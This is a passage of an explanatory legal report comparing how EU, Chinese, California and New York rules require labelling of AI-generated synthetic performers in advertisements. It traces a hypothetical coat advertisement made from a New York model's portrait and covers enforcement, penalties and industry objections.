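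The label is still weak evidence against her. A brand may rely on its agency's word without knowing which pictures the agency used. Suppose advertisers label 60% of the synthetic figures that copy nobody and 50% of those made from a model's portrait (both percentages are invented). The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2, which barely favours the brand. The legal definition also depends on whether the figure is recognisable as a real person, not on which pictures it was made from. If an agency alters a model's portrait until nobody would know her, the result can be a synthetic performer even though it came from her picture.

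A missing label doesn't establish a face's origin, because the figure may be a photographed person, a replica used with consent, or a synthetic performer whose advertiser broke the law. But if a brand publishes a face in New York without a label and later answers a complaint by saying that AI invented the person, its own account implies that the advertisement should have had one. The brand can avoid liability by showing that it didn't know the performer was synthetic when it published the advertisement.

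The duty applies only if the advertiser has "actual knowledge" of the synthetic performer. A brand that buys a finished picture without asking how it was made may therefore owe no disclosure, which gives it a reason not to ask. Once a brand adds the label, though, it can hardly claim that it didn't know AI was involved.

The word "performer" may leave a gap, because someone who has never modelled or acted isn't obviously a "natural performer". An advertiser could argue that a figure recognisable as that person still counts as synthetic. California's equivalent, SB 1050, avoids the problem by referring to any identifiable natural "person". The governor signed it on 16 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) has no actual-knowledge condition and requires wording similar to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human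 performer is depicted".

An advertiser should choose between those two phrases carefully, because "no human performer is depicted" could be false in a process like Huffer's, where a generated face may sit on a photographed body. It is also unclear whether SB 1050 covers still pictures. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026) refers to video and audio advertisements, but the statute's definition also includes a "digital communication, or other representation".

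Another California bill from the same session, SB 1111, deals with recognisable people. It extends the state's laws on the unauthorised use of a person's identity to digital replicas, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check-In* lists the bill as signed.

### One advertisement under all four

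In a hypothetical example, a coat company in Copenhagen hires an agency in Berlin. In November 2026 a designer at the agency opens an image model that she downloaded in 2024 and runs on her own computer. She gives it a portrait of Ana, a New York model, and it generates a picture of a woman in a raincoat. The designer then uses the AI tool in a commercial editing program to replace the street behind the woman. The company runs the advertisement on a social platform in Germany, New York and California, and on a shopping platform in China. Ana sees it and recognises her own face.

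| Rules | Who had to mark or label it | Who could read the result | Who could demand records under these rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The agency, if the picture is a deepfake, and probably the editing company if its AI tool was new | Viewers, and anyone with a matching detector | National regulators |
| China | The coat company, by declaring it, and then the platform | Viewers, and anyone who opens the metadata | Chinese authorities |
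| California | The editing company | Anyone, with the editing company's free tool | The Attorney General and local government lawyers |
| New York | The coat company, if it knew the woman was synthetic and she isn't recognisable | Viewers | Probably the attorney general |

The table omits the company that released the image model, although its tool received Ana's portrait. EU law doesn't exempt open-source systems from Article 50, but a generator from 2024 had until 2 December to comply, and an update wouldn't change the copy on the designer's computer. California's law now also covers developers of tools with fewer than a million users. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. But it has no duty to monitor its licensees, and it may not know that the designer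 exists.

California will also bar hosting platforms from distributing systems that fail to comply with its law, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. From 2027 this should make unmarked models harder to find, but it can't remove the copies that people already have.

The editing program, by contrast, could leave a detailed mark. Its AI tool replaced the background, which isn't a minor modification, so the California disclosure would give the program's name and version, the time, an identifier and the word "altered". These details would be true, but anyone reading them would naturally assume that the tool had altered a photograph, when the picture it received was itself generated. The mark would give Ana good evidence about where the street in the background came from, but none about the face.

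The visible labels would also imply different things about the woman. In Germany the agency should disclose a deepfake, because she resembles an existing person. In New York the coat company would add a synthetic performer label only if it thought she was not recognisable as an existing person. If both labels appeared, Ana's lawyer could ask the two companies to explain the difference, though the German label might refer to the street rather than the woman.

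The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, isn't about AI, but it would probably help Ana more than complaining to a regulator. It lets her ask the agency for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, including her portrait, and for any available information about where that data came from. The agency normally has a month to answer, and she doesn't have to sue first. If she doubts the answer, she can complain to the data protection authority. In New York she could sue the coat company and seek its files in disclosure, as Pujols may do with Rainbow.

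### Enforcement

Most of these duties are months old. In China, where they have applied longest, Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported that companies including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Douyin and Xiaohongshu had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools when enforcement began. The report is evidence that large services had prepared, but weak evidence about small shops and agencies. As of early December 2026, the Western laws had not led to a well-known penalty against an advertiser.

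The penalties differ widely. A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. California's Transparency Act sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation. New York charges $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is less than many photo shoots cost. McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the New York law doesn't expressly let private individuals sue, so a model who spots an unlabelled synthetic performer probably has to persuade the state to act.

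SB 1050 may be more useful to a model. It can be enforced under California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs sue if they lost money or property because of the violation. She would still have to prove that she lost work because of an unlabelled figure. If a court finds that an advertisement broke the law, any platform that receives the order must also stop showing the advertisement.

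### What advertisers and performers object to

The advertising industry opposed SB 1050 because it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). The Motion Picture Association also opposed it, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1050 (Ashby)*. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* argues that advertisers don't have to announce that they use actors, and favors requiring disclosure only where viewers might think they are seeing a real customer.

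This objection is reasonable if the only aim is to prevent deception, since few people think the woman in a coat advertisement is a satisfied customer. But New York's duty to disclose doesn't depend on deception, as Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out. The narrower rule would also exempt most fashion advertising, so those brands would no longer have to state early on that the figure depicts no particular person.

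California's legislature tried to answer the free speech argument in advance by calling the disclosure "purely factual", because American courts more readily accept compelled statements in advertising when they are factual and uncontroversial. That description fits when nobody disputes that the figure is synthetic, but it fits less well when a model says the face is hers, because the advertiser then has to state the fact that is in dispute.

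SB 1050 expressly leaves advertisers free to create and distribute synthetic content as long as they disclose it. Angelique Ashby, the senator who wrote it, wrongly described it as "disallowing AI to replace real people". The performers' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill, and the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called the law an important step in a broader effort to ensure that companies don't use AI at the expense of human creativity and consent.

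A correctly labelled advertisement can still take work from models or draw on their photographs. Foley & Lardner describe a typical case in which a brand hires a model for one campaign and later uses AI to put her likeness in outfits that nobody discussed with her. They recommend that models negotiate audit rights, advance notice of new uses and takedown clauses. An audit right could let a model inspect the prompts and source images without a lawsuit, which none of the four sets of rules lets her do. Such a right would not have helped Lin Guanyi, because she had no contract with Life8.
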